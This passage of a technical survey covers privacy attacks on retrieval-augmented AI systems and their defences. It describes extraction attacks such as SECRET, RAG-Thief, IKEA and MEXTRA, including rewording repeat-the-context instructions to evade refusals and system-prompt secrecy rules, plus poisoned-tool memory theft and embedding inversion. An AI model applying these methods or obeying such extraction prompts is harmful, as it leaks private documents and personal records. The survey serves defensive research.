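A test can also mislead if the stored and absent documents differ in some other way. If all the stored articles date from before 2024 and all the absent ones from after it, a program could separate them by date without querying the system, and an attack that picked up on the same difference would look successful. Anderson and colleagues and Naseh and colleagues each avoided this by splitting a single collection at random. Chen and colleagues went further and split each user's own memories, so that the stored and absent statements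 concerned the same person. Li and colleagues' paper is inconsistent. It describes taking the absent documents used to set the threshold from other sources, but its account of the experiments describes a random split.

A real attacker has no random split to work with. The competitor would have to set a threshold using documents that are certainly not in the pump company's store, such as other manufacturers' published recall notices. Those differ from an internal draft in style and detail, and the assistant's model may have been trained on some of them. A threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the notices might therefore give a quite different rate on internal drafts, and the competitor would have no easy way to check. A publisher is better placed because it can write articles in its usual style, keep them unpublished, and see how the system answers questions about them.

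## Can an outsider copy out what the store contains?

Unlike membership inference, extraction doesn't require the attacker to already have the document. Someone who knows only that the pump company's customer assistant answers questions about pumps could try to copy out the company's manuals, service notes and contracts.

### Getting a document fetched and getting it repeated

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, divide the attacker's task into two problems: making the retriever return documents the attacker has not seen yet (the retrieval problem), and making the model repeat them (the generation problem). An attack may solve only one of them. A question about a new subject may fetch new documents, but the model might answer in one sentence and leave out the rest of their contents. An instruction to repeat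 the whole prompt may get the model to output everything retrieved, but the retriever may return the same documents every time.

The i-th query in their framework therefore combines a fixed part with a part that changes:

$$\hat p_i=\mathcal{J}(p_e)\oplus t_i$$

Here t_i is the retrieval trigger, the text that determines which documents are retrieved. p_e is the instruction to repeat those documents verbatim, and 𝒥 is any rewording that stops the model from refusing. Their attack, SECRET, finds this rewording by having language models revise the instruction.

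He and colleagues count a document d as extracted from a response r if

$$\mathrm{dist}(d,\phi(r))\le\tau$$

where φ(r) is the copied text without the surrounding reply and dist is the share of characters that would have to change to turn one text into the other. They set τ to 0.1, so a copy with a few spelling corrections still counts, but a summary does not.

### The first attacks

*The Good and the Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the earliest studies of the problem. It tested stores of medical conversations and Enron emails with Llama models and GPT-3.5, using a retriever that returned two documents per query. Each query combined text that determined which documents were retrieved with a plain request to repeat the context. The models often complied, but the attack had no way to avoid documents it had already extracted. When *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) reran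 the attack on medical conversations with 250 queries, it leaked 650 passages, of which only 103 were distinct.

*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) tested a similar attack on 25 real products called custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people build with their own instructions and files. All 25 leaked stored text within two queries. With 100 queries, the attack recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words).

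In a broader survey, He and colleagues report that a tool called GPTs-Filtor found file leakage in 618 of 1,331 custom GPTs. The leaks exposed 3,645 files, including a bank's internal audit records.

Zeng and colleagues also found that a model was less likely to recite its training data when it received retrieved text. If this holds generally, a company that moves private documents from a model's training data to a store reduces the risk of leaks from the training data but creates a risk of leaks from the store.

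Later work has done little to confirm this finding. He and colleagues ran SECRET on models without a store and extracted none of the documents, but they did this to rule out memorised text as an explanation for their results. They did not compare how much training data a model recites with and without retrieval. Later extraction studies have focused on text extracted from the store, so the evidence still comes mainly from experiments with models from 2023 or earlier.

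### How many queries would it take?

Suppose a store holds N = 1,000 documents and each query returns k = 5 of them at random. A given document escapes one query with a probability of 1 − 5/1,000 = 0.995, so the expected share of the store that n queries reveal is

$$C(n)=1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{N}\Big)^n$$

If each query returns five documents from a store of 1,000 and no document ever comes back twice, 200 queries reveal everything. With random draws, 200 queries reveal about 63% of the store and 600 reveal about 95%, because later queries return more repeats. The first query returns five new documents, the 201st returns 1.8 on average, and the 601st returns a new document about a quarter of the time.

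Real attackers would be glad to do as well as that. They can send random questions, but they can't draw random documents, because the retriever returns whatever lies closest to each question. Some documents are close to many questions and keep coming back, while a note on an unusual subject may never appear. In He and colleagues' main tests, the store held 1,000 documents and each query returned ten. Random draws would have revealed 63% of the store after 100 queries and 95% after 300. When the researchers used random passages from public text as triggers, they copied out 21% and 33%. (A few of the failures were refusals and not repeats.)

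Adaptive attacks use what has already leaked to choose the next query. In *RAG-Thief* (2024), Jiang, Pan and colleagues had a language model continue the leaked text forwards or backwards, and used the continuation as the next query. This suits a book split into overlapping passages, because the end of one passage resembles the start of the next. It should work less well on separate records, such as patients' questions, because one doesn't continue another. The team tested the attack on passages from emails, medical conversations and Harry Potter, with three passages retrieved per query, and reported recovering more than 70% of the text in some stores.

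He et al. found that an attacker who aims each query as far as possible from everything already extracted does worse than one who uses random passages. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most points are about equally far from the known documents, and nearly all of those points are far from every other document too. Programs that search for such queries also tend to produce gibberish, which has an embedding unlike that of any real text.

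SECRET therefore searches for documents similar to those it has already extracted. Its first trigger is a random passage from a source such as Wikipedia. Once this retrieves a document, a small language model writes the next trigger by blending that document with details from an unrelated text. For example, if the attack has extracted a service note on leaking seals, the next trigger might be an invented note on leaking seals in a dairy. This is similar enough to retrieve other service notes without retrieving the same one again. When similar triggers stop retrieving new documents, the attack starts again with another random passage.

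The table shows how much each part contributed for GPT-4o mini and medical conversations. The last row is calculated from the formula above, assuming perfect copying.

| How the attacker chooses triggers | Copied after 100 queries | Copied after 300 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages only | 20.8% | 32.5% |
| Blends near leaked documents only | 22.3% | 42.0% |
| Alternating between the two | 24.9% | 52.2% |
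| Alternating, with outlying documents first | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| Random draws of documents (calculated) | 63% | 95% |

Adaptive triggers make little difference at first, when almost everything retrieved is new. They matter more later. After 300 queries, the best version had copied 54% of the store, compared with 33% for random passages. The paper's main results give 45.7% for what appears to be the same set-up, so differences of a few points between versions may be noise.

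### Newer models and older attacks

He and colleagues also ran the earlier attacks on four models that were current in early 2025. The table gives the share of 1,000 medical conversations copied after 300 queries, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told the model not to disclose stored text.

| Attack | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
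| *The Good and the Bad* | 8%, 0% | 24%, 1% | 23%, 0% | 24%, 8% |
| *Spill the Beans* | 11%, 0% | 6%, 0% | 18%, 0% | 19%, 18% |
| *RAG-Thief* | 0%, 0% | 25%, 0% | 39%, 0% | 45%, 0% |
| SECRET | 37%, 34% | 49%, 48% | 48%, 46% | 49%, 49% |

The abstract's claim that other attacks extract nothing from Claude is true only with the added instruction. The paper also attributes Claude's resistance under the ordinary prompt to a refusal rate of nearly 100% for earlier attacks, but its own table shows rates between zero and 45%. Claude refused none of RAG-Thief's queries and still leaked no document verbatim, so it must usually have replied in some other way, perhaps by summarising.

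The second figure in each pair somewhat overstates SECRET's advantage, because SECRET can adapt its wording to the instruction it faces while the older attacks keep theirs. Someone who updated an older attack would probably get more than zero. The results still show that a model's refusal to obey one phrasing is weak evidence of how it would respond to another.

### Estimating what the store is about

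Lyu and colleagues address the retrieval problem by estimating which subjects the store covers. Their attack, ALDEN, extracts keywords from each leaked passage, groups similar ones, and weights each group by its size. If half the keywords from the pump company's assistant concern seals and a tenth concern motors, the attacker infers that the store holds much more about seals than about motors.

Following those weights alone would produce more and more questions about seals. ALDEN therefore also picks topics whose embeddings are far apart, has a language model write a candidate query for each, and scores candidate j as

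$$s_j=w_j\Big(1-\max_i J(T_i,T_j)\Big)$$

Here w_j is the estimated weight of the candidate's topics, T_j is the set of those topics, and J measures how much they overlap with the topics T_i of an earlier query. A candidate scores high if its topics are common in the store and no earlier query has covered them.

With 250 queries aimed at personal details, the ALDEN attack extracted 574 different passages from a medical store running on Llama 2 7B, compared with 445 for the best earlier attack. On Enron emails, 86% of its queries extracted at least one personal detail, such as a phone number or email address.

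Some of the totals are hard to interpret. In an untargeted test, ALDEN leaked 1,182 passages, 594 of them distinct. But 250 queries that return three passages each can put at most 750 in the prompt, so the researchers must have counted something other than retrieved passages. The comparison between attacks may still be fair if the researchers counted the same way for each.

### Copying the substance with ordinary questions

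In all of these attacks, the attacker asks for stored text outright, which makes them easy to recognise. In IKEA, the attack in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker asks only questions that a normal user might ask. The attacker starts with a list of terms from the store's subject area and writes a question around one of them. The attacker then favours related terms if the answer is informative and avoids them if the system refuses or cannot answer. The collected answers restate much of the documents' content in different words.

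Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, argue that both IKEA and RAG-Thief react too much to the latest answer. RAG-Thief can drift away from what the store contains, and IKEA can circle around one subject. They describe the ideal alternative mathematically. Given the history h of questions and results so far, the value of a new question q is the number of unseen documents it can be expected to fetch:

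$$\Delta(q\mid h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|D_k(q)\setminus D_{\text{seen}}|\ \big|\ h\,\big]$$

Yao and colleagues prove that an attacker who always asks the question with the highest Δ will, on average, cover at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best possible strategy would with the same number of questions. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question can only lose value as other questions reveal the documents it would have fetched.

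No outsider can calculate Δ, because the answers don't show which documents the system fetched. The attack they built, RAGCrawler, estimates it with a graph. After each answer, a language model extracts facts as pairs of things and the relationship between them, and adds them to the attacker's graph. A question that adds many new facts has probably fetched new documents. To choose a subject e for the next question, the attack uses a score that includes

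$$\bar g_e+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_e+1}}$$

where ḡ_e is how much the graph grew after earlier questions about e, n_e is how many of the N questions so far were about it, and c sets the weight of the bonus for subjects the attack has seldom tried. The score also favours subjects with few connections and gaps where similar subjects have a known fact. If the graph contains a warranty period for two of the company's pumps but not for a third, RAGCrawler may ask about the third. A language model writes the question in natural language, and the attack discards it if it is too similar to an earlier one.

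Yao and colleagues tested the attacks on four sets of 1,000 scientific and medical documents each, using four models, including GPT-4o mini. Each question fetched ten documents. After 1,000 questions, RAGCrawler had covered 66.8% of the store on average, IKEA 46.1% and RAG-Thief 9.6%. On COVID-19 papers, RAGCrawler covered 49% and IKEA 18%.

A document counts as covered if the system fetched it for a question it did not refuse. The answer may have used only one sentence of the document, so an attacker with 66.8% coverage may have less than two thirds of the text. That figure is also well short of ideal for retrieval, because 1,000 random draws of ten documents would almost certainly include every document in the store. The 63% guarantee applies to an attacker who knows Δ exactly, and the proof does not establish how close the graph's estimates are to Δ.

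The researchers also built a substitute assistant from the stolen answers. Its answers scored up to 0.699 for similarity to the original's, where 1 means the same meaning. A competitor might find that good enough for routine questions about pumps, but would still lack the exact tolerances and part numbers that the stolen answers left out.

### Six attacks in one benchmark

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks on medical conversations, Enron emails, questions about Harry Potter and entries on Pokémon. Its retrieval score is the number of different documents an attack fetches divided by the total number it fetches, counting repeats. An attack that fetches 600 documents, of which 150 are different, scores 25%, whatever share of the store those 150 make up.

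They then added a rule that each new query must also differ from the attacker's earlier queries. The table shows the average retrieval scores without and with this rule.

| How the attack chooses its queries | Original | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 25.1% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| CopyBreak, a later version of RAG-Thief | 26.5% | 27.7% |
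| Tokens fitted to the embedding of a random passage | 56.9% | 71.8% |
| DGEA: tokens fitted to a point far from extracted documents | 60.9% | 67.2% |

These results seem to contradict the other studies, because DGEA has the best original score here but uses the strategy that He and colleagues found to be worse than random passages. One reason is that DGEA does well only when the attacker has the same embedding model as the store, and an outsider may not know which model that is. Qi and colleagues found that DGEA's score drops sharply with a different model, while IKEA and CopyBreak are barely affected.

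IKEA's lead over RAG-Thief also disappears in the benchmark. Yao and colleagues counted a refused query as fetching nothing, whereas the benchmark counts every document the retriever returned, even if the model then refused to answer. An attack that the model often refuses will therefore score better on the benchmark than under their method.

When attackers asked the models to repeat the retrieved text, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced it more faithfully than two small open models did. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' greater skill at following instructions.

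The choice of measure again affects IKEA's results. On Chinese and Vietnamese medical texts, its scores for word-for-word overlap were 0.2% and 2%, compared with 53% and 99% for DGEA. Low scores are expected because IKEA doesn't try to copy wording, but the formula also understates its performance. Attacks that ask for repetition get a separate score for each retrieved document, while IKEA gets one score for its whole answer, and the formula then divides both by the number of documents. If each query fetches five documents, IKEA can't score above 20%.

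### Copying an agent's memory

The generation problem is different for agents, because their output may not be text. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that can only search and click, so asking it to print its memory achieves nothing. The paper's attack, MEXTRA, asks the agent for the earlier users' requests that it retrieved into its prompt as examples, and tells it how to output them with the actions it has. The shopping agent, for instance, can type them into the website's search box.

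The researchers tested this on the shopping agent and a health-record agent, both running on GPT-4o with 200 stored requests. With 30 prompts, the attack recovered 50 different requests from the health-record agent and 26 from the shopping agent. When the prompts did not specify a suitable form of output, the numbers fell to 36 and 6.

Most prompts extracted everything the agent had retrieved, so the main limit was how many different records the prompts could make it retrieve. The health-record agent retrieved four records per prompt, and 30 random draws of four would have covered about 91 of the 200 records. MEXTRA's prompts covered 55. The shopping agent retrieved three at a time, and MEXTRA's prompts covered 27 records where random draws would have covered about 73. The prompts all asked for much the same thing, so they tended to retrieve the same records.

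An attacker who knows how the memory compares texts can extract more records. The shopping agent compared texts by embeddings, and putting a different product category in front of each of 50 prompts raised the number of records retrieved from 35 to 84. Memories that compared texts by edit distance generally leaked more. With 200 records and 30 prompts, switching the shopping agent from embeddings to edit distance raised the number of extracted requests from 26 to 46.

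The number of extracted requests usually grew with the size of the memory, but the share fell. Attackers extracted 31 requests (62%) from the health-record agent when its memory held 50, and 59 (12%) when it held 500. The paper concludes from the higher counts that a larger memory is riskier. That is true for the operator, who has more leaked records to answer for, but a person whose medical details are in the store is less likely to have them extracted from a large one.

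MEXTRA works because all users share one memory. The researchers point out that a separate memory for each user would limit the attack. *Isolated but Exposed* describes SPORE, an attack that gets around this protection. The attacker controls an external tool that the victim's agent uses. The agent has legitimate access to its user's memories, and the tool's output can influence which ones it retrieves and sends back in later calls. SPORE also uses the memory itself to maintain this influence across sessions.

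The attack extracted up to 80% of records when users could trigger it any number of times, and 47% when they triggered it only 20 times. If users log in to the tool through a standard authorisation system, the attacker can also tell whose memories they are. Giving each employee at the pump company a private memory would stop colleagues from reading it through the shared assistant, but would not stop a dishonest supplier of a calendar tool from doing so.

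### Graph-structured stores

*Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) found that turning a corpus into a graph can reduce leakage of raw text but makes entities and relationships easier to extract. An attacker might not get the pump company's contract with Norrby Steel word for word, but could learn who supplies which parts and on what terms.

The benchmark supports this. Qi and colleagues stored the same medical conversations and emails as whole documents, as fixed-length passages and as graph relationships, then measured how much private information each attack obtained per token retrieved. The attacks obtained the most from graph relationships, because these contain little else, and the least from fixed-length passages. Graphs also help the attacker with the retrieval problem, because an answer about one entity names its neighbours, which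 the attacker can ask about next. Xu and colleagues list another attack that works through graph neighbourhoods like this.

### Stealing the index

Someone who steals a copy of the index doesn't need to query the system. If the index includes the passages, the thief can read them. If the operator stores the passages elsewhere, the thief has only the embeddings and can try to turn them back into text, which is called embedding inversion.

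The best-known method comes from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023), and works by guessing and correcting. The attacker must be able to run the encoder f that produced the stolen embeddings, which is easy if the operator uses a published one. The attacker first embeds a large collection of other texts and trains a language model to write a text from its embedding. Given a stolen embedding e, this model produces a rough first guess x₀. The attacker embeds the guess and sees how far f(x₀) is from e. A second model, g, trained to correct such errors, then writes a better guess:

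$$x_{t+1}=g\big(e,\,x_t,\,f(x_t)\big)$$

The attacker repeats this step, keeping the guesses whose embeddings are closest to e.

Suppose the stolen embedding of a contract passage is (0.6, 0.8). The first guess, a sentence about deliveries from Norrby Steel, has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), so the similarity is 0.96. g uses the direction of the difference between the two embeddings to change the guess to a sentence about paying Norrby Steel. The new sentence has the embedding (0.65, 0.76), and the similarity rises to nearly 1. Many unrelated sentences would fit a two-number embedding equally well, but very few short texts fit the hundreds of numbers in a real one, which is why the method can recover exact wording.

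Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts, which are about two sentences long. Exact recovery was much rarer for 128-token passages, which are closer in length to what a retrieval corpus stores. But an imperfect reconstruction can still reveal names and subjects, which may be enough for a thief.

Keeping the choice of encoder secret offers less protection than it once seemed to. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one, without any examples of the same text in both. They could then classify documents and infer facts about them, though this falls short of recovering the full text. Numbers are probably among the hardest details to recover with either method. Changing one digit of Norrby's account number barely changes what the contract is about, so it should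 barely move the embedding, and a reconstruction could give the right supplier but the wrong account number.

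## What limits leakage from a store, and at what cost?

The surest way to keep a document from someone is to leave it out of their searches. If the pump company's assistant knows who is asking, its software can look up which documents that person may read and rank only those. For a user u who may read the documents A(u), the retriever returns

$$E(Q,u)=\text{the } k \text{ passages in } A(u) \text{ with the highest } S(Q,T)$$

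Documents outside A(u) never reach the prompt, so the model can't repeat them, however the question is worded. Answer quality suffers little, because users lose only passages they had no right to see. But every copy of a document needs the same permissions. If a GraphRAG summary or a shared memory draws on the contract with Norrby Steel, it must be as restricted as the contract. The company also has to update the index when an employee changes jobs.

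Some systems search the whole store and remove forbidden passages afterwards. Suppose such a system retrieves three passages (k = 3) when a customer asks about a leaking seal. Three drafts of the recall notice rank highest, and a public manual page comes fourth. The filter removes the drafts and leaves nothing to answer from. With access control before the search, the customer would get an answer from the manual. A competitor who gets good answers about every other fault might guess that the store holds restricted documents about the seal.

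Leaving forbidden passages in the prompt and telling the model to keep them secret is an even weaker defense. The SECRET attack by He and colleagues copied much of the test store even when the system prompt contained such an instruction.

Access control also can't stop people who are allowed to read documents from copying them in bulk. For example, a company may let any customer read any manual, but it may not want a competitor with a customer account to copy them all.

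### Slowing down bulk copying

A rate limit is the simplest measure. If each question fetches k passages, copying N passages takes at least N/k questions. At five passages per question and 50 questions a day, an attacker with one account would need at least 400 days to copy 100,000 passages, though 40 accounts could cut that to ten days. The limit does little against someone interested in one document, since membership inference can work with five to 30 questions. A low limit would also annoy a service engineer with a long list of faults to look up.

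Qi and colleagues tested several other defences in their February 2026 benchmark of extraction attacks. One was a similarity threshold, which makes the retriever discard passages that match the query poorly even if they are in the top k. The table shows the average retrieval score, which is the share of fetched documents that were not repeats.

| Attack | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
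| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Tokens fitted to a random passage | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold works against the first two attacks because their queries don't resemble anything in the store. On medical conversations, those queries typically had similarity scores around 0.2, compared with 0.4 for CopyBreak and IKEA, which write natural sentences about the store's subject. (IKEA's retrieval score may have risen because the threshold removed more repeats than new documents.) A threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack, but recall, the share of relevant documents that the retriever finds, dropped sharply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. He et al. also found that thresholds weakened SECRET but didn't stop it, and made the system less useful.

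Another defence has a language model reject questions that look like attempts to copy the store. It blocked most queries from the attacks that order the model to repeat its context, but not IKEA's ordinary-looking questions. An instruction in the system prompt not to reveal private text had the same weakness.

Telling the model to summarise the passages reduced copying in all the attacks. On Vietnamese medical texts, it cut DGEA's word-for-word overlap from 99% to 13%, though on Chinese ones only from 53% to 21%. But a summary still reveals some of the passages' content, and the attacker can still reach just as many documents. Qi and colleagues measured the effect on honest users only for the threshold, so they don't report how many ordinary questions the query filter would reject or how much useful detail the summaries would leave out.

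They also tested two methods that rewrite the text before the answering model receives it. VAGUE-GATE paraphrases sensitive parts of the retrieved passages but gave only moderate protection because it left the surrounding text largely unchanged. SAGE rewrites the whole corpus in advance and reduced copying more than VAGUE-GATE, summarising or the system prompt did. Rewriting 1,300 Pokémon entries with SAGE cost $1.60, but rewriting 517,000 Enron emails was estimated to cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. SAGE is designed to keep the documents' meaning, so a competitor could still find the rewritten text useful.

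An operator can also check each answer for long runs of words copied from the store. An attacker could avoid this check by asking for a translation, and the answers to IKEA's queries contain little copied wording anyway. The check would also block answers to customers who need the exact wording of a warranty. Only the rate limit firmly caps what one account can obtain by asking ordinary questions.

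### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single document from a system's output, whatever they ask. Let D and D′ be two stores that are identical except that one contains an extra document. A randomised system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

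If ε and δ are small, adding the draft recall notice to the store hardly changes the probability of any answer. δ allows for rare failures and needs to be well below one divided by the number of documents. A program that published each document with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but it would publish about ten documents from a store of 10,000.

The definition also limits membership inference, as *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) explains. The table uses that paper's formulas with δ = 0.

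| ε | Largest change in an output's probability | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 20 times | 20% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 0.993 |
| 10 | 22,026 times | Over 99.99% | 0.99995 |

An ε of 10 therefore guarantees almost no protection against membership inference, but it is the main setting in three of the five private RAG systems that Zhang compares. Zhang, who co-wrote two of the five, found no justification for it based on real deployments. He concludes that researchers use it because the methods become useful at that value. Only tests can show whether the systems protect documents much better than the guarantee requires.

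### Answering by noisy vote

Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*. It retrieves 30 to 50 documents and gives each to a separate copy of the model. Each copy votes for the next token of the answer, and the system adds random noise to the vote counts before choosing the token.

Suppose 35 of 50 copies vote for "ceramic" and 15 for "rubber". Replacing one document changes at most one vote, and adding noise of a few votes hides that change without affecting the winner. RobustRAG limits the influence of planted text in a similar way. But the noise also hides an answer found in only one document, such as an account number in Norrby's contract.

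Every token chosen by vote uses up some of the privacy budget, the total ε that the operator allows. In one of the paper's examples, the system was asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, and the budget ran out after "The Great Gatsby is a". An improved version first checks, again with noise, whether at least half the copies choose the same token as a model without documents. If they do, it uses that token and saves the budget for words that depend on the store. On trivia questions with a small model, OPT 1.3B, this raised the best accuracy at ε = 10 from 49% to 57%. Across the models and question sets, the improved version mostly needed an ε of at least 10 per answer to beat a model without retrieval.

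In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) limit leakage with less of a trade-off by releasing only keywords. The model writes an answer from each of 80 documents, and the system counts how many answers contain each word. Replacing one document changes each count by at most one, so it changes the gap between two counts by at most two. If the last word selected leads the next word by more than two, replacing a document can't change which words are selected. The system adds noise to its check of this gap and, if the check passes, gives the words to the model for a final answer. If the check fails, the model answers without the store.

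This method began to help slightly at an ε of about 2. With Llama 3.2 3B on Natural Questions, a score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 21.7 without retrieval to 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. Each test had only 100 questions, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Larger models did better, and at ε = 3 Qwen 2.5 32B nearly matched ordinary RAG.

### When the questions add up

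Those guarantees cover a single answer. Someone who asks similar questions many times can average out the noise, so the protection weakens. Under basic composition, the total for T answers is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

At ε = 1 per answer, 100 answers give a total ε of 100. Zhang calculates that the tightest general bound, with a total δ of one in a million, lowers this only to about 83.5. At ε = 10 per answer, 100 answers give a total ε of 1,000, and the tighter bound makes almost no difference.

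One alternative, *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives each document its own privacy budget, enough for M answers. A question uses budget only from documents whose relevance passes a threshold, and the system stops using a document when its budget runs out. If each use takes ε_q, the total stays at Mε_q however many questions people ask.

In the main tests, M was 1, so the system stopped using a document after charging it for one question. With a total ε of 10, three models of up to 7 billion parameters usually answered 100 questions more accurately than without retrieval. Giving each answer a separate budget required a total ε of more than 1,000 for similar accuracy. However, in two of the three general-knowledge sets, few questions needed the same documents. At the pump company, one customer's question about leaking seals could use up the budget of the service notes that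 the next customer needs. Zhang calculates that when M is 1, a document relevant to a quarter of all questions has a half-life of fewer than three questions. An attacker could also use up the budgets on purpose.

Wu and colleagues suggest adding earlier answers to the store as documents, which causes no further privacy loss. They also tested a version that adjusts the threshold for each question, so that fewer documents lose privacy budget unnecessarily. It did better on related questions but worse on unrelated ones, because setting the threshold uses some of the budget.

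On medical conversations, both versions cut the AUROC of the Interrogation Attack from about 0.6 to 0.5, which is chance. The attack was already weak on this store. When M is 1, the target document can contribute to answering at most one of the attack's 30 questions, which probably explains much of the protection.

### Searching a synthetic corpus

An operator can instead use the whole privacy budget once, to create a synthetic corpus. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that groups documents by subject, using noisy keyword counts. A language model then writes a new text for each group. For every token, the method limits each document's contribution to the model's scores for the possible next tokens, adds up the scores across the group, and picks a token at random according to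 the totals. The assistant searches only the new texts, so further questions don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows a different system, which adds noise to each answer at ε = 10, so the total ε across all answers is about 1,000 to 10,000.

| Test | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | Synthetic corpus, total ε = 10 | Noise in every answer |
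|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented diseases, 1,000 questions | 0% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| Film recommendations, 500 questions | 44% | 71% | 54% | 57% |
| Quiz questions, 102 questions | 88% | 95% | 91% | 85% |

The synthetic corpus keeps a useful part of the benefit of retrieval at a far lower total ε, but it does badly on rare subjects. With another model, Phi-4-mini, accuracy was 79% for diseases that appeared in more than 150 documents, but below 1% for those in 30 or fewer. Mori and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a system that reliably answered questions about a rare disease would reveal that the store held a record of it.

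The researchers also asked 100 questions designed to extract patients' names. Ordinary RAG revealed 81 to 90 full names, depending on the model, while RAG on the synthetic corpus revealed at most about one. The privacy guarantee is weaker than this result suggests, because its δ is 0.001. The company would have to rewrite the affected texts whenever documents changed, and a document used in several versions would use up more privacy budget each time.

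### People, facts and sources

These systems all protect individual documents, but a person may appear in many. Under Zhang's general bound, an ε of 10 for each document becomes 200 for a patient with 20 records. A seal fault described in 100 service notes could also appear in an answer, even if the system protected every note.

Showing sources also breaks the guarantee. An assistant can display the draft recall notice only if the notice is in the store, so a customer who sees it knows it is there. Randomly choosing which documents to show doesn't solve this, because the definition allows the system to show any identifiable document with probability at most δ. An operator who wants this kind of privacy must give up direct links to the original documents, which are one of the benefits of RAG.

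### Protecting the stored embeddings

Someone who steals the index can bypass all limits on questions and answers. Ordinary encryption of disks and backups makes a stolen backup useless without the key. It doesn't affect search quality, because the software decrypts the embeddings before comparing them, but it also doesn't stop an intruder who can read the running server's memory.

Homomorphic encryption lets software calculate with encrypted numbers, so a server can compare embeddings without decrypting them. The ranking can stay almost the same, but the search takes far more computing power. A much cheaper method multiplies every embedding x and every query embedding q by the same secret rotation R. Because

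$$(Rq)\cdot(Rx)=q\cdot x$$

the ranking doesn't change at all. However, the distances between embeddings don't change either. A thief who knows the encoder and the texts behind enough of the embeddings can work out R. The method that Jha and colleagues used to translate embeddings from an unknown model might make even those texts unnecessary.

Adding random noise to the stored embeddings affects the ranking, mainly among documents with similar scores. Suppose an embedding has length 1 and contains 768 numbers, and the operator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each number. The noise has a length of about 0.02 × √768 = 0.55, more than half that of the embedding, but it usually changes the score against a query of length 1 by only about 0.02. A contract that scores 0.96 would almost certainly stay ahead of a page that scores 0.80, while two drafts at 0.95 and 0.94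 could easily swap places.

Mori and colleagues classify this kind of noise as a defence without differential privacy. The operator would have to test how much noise stops embedding inversion, and an attacker who knows the noise level could train the inversion model on noisy embeddings.
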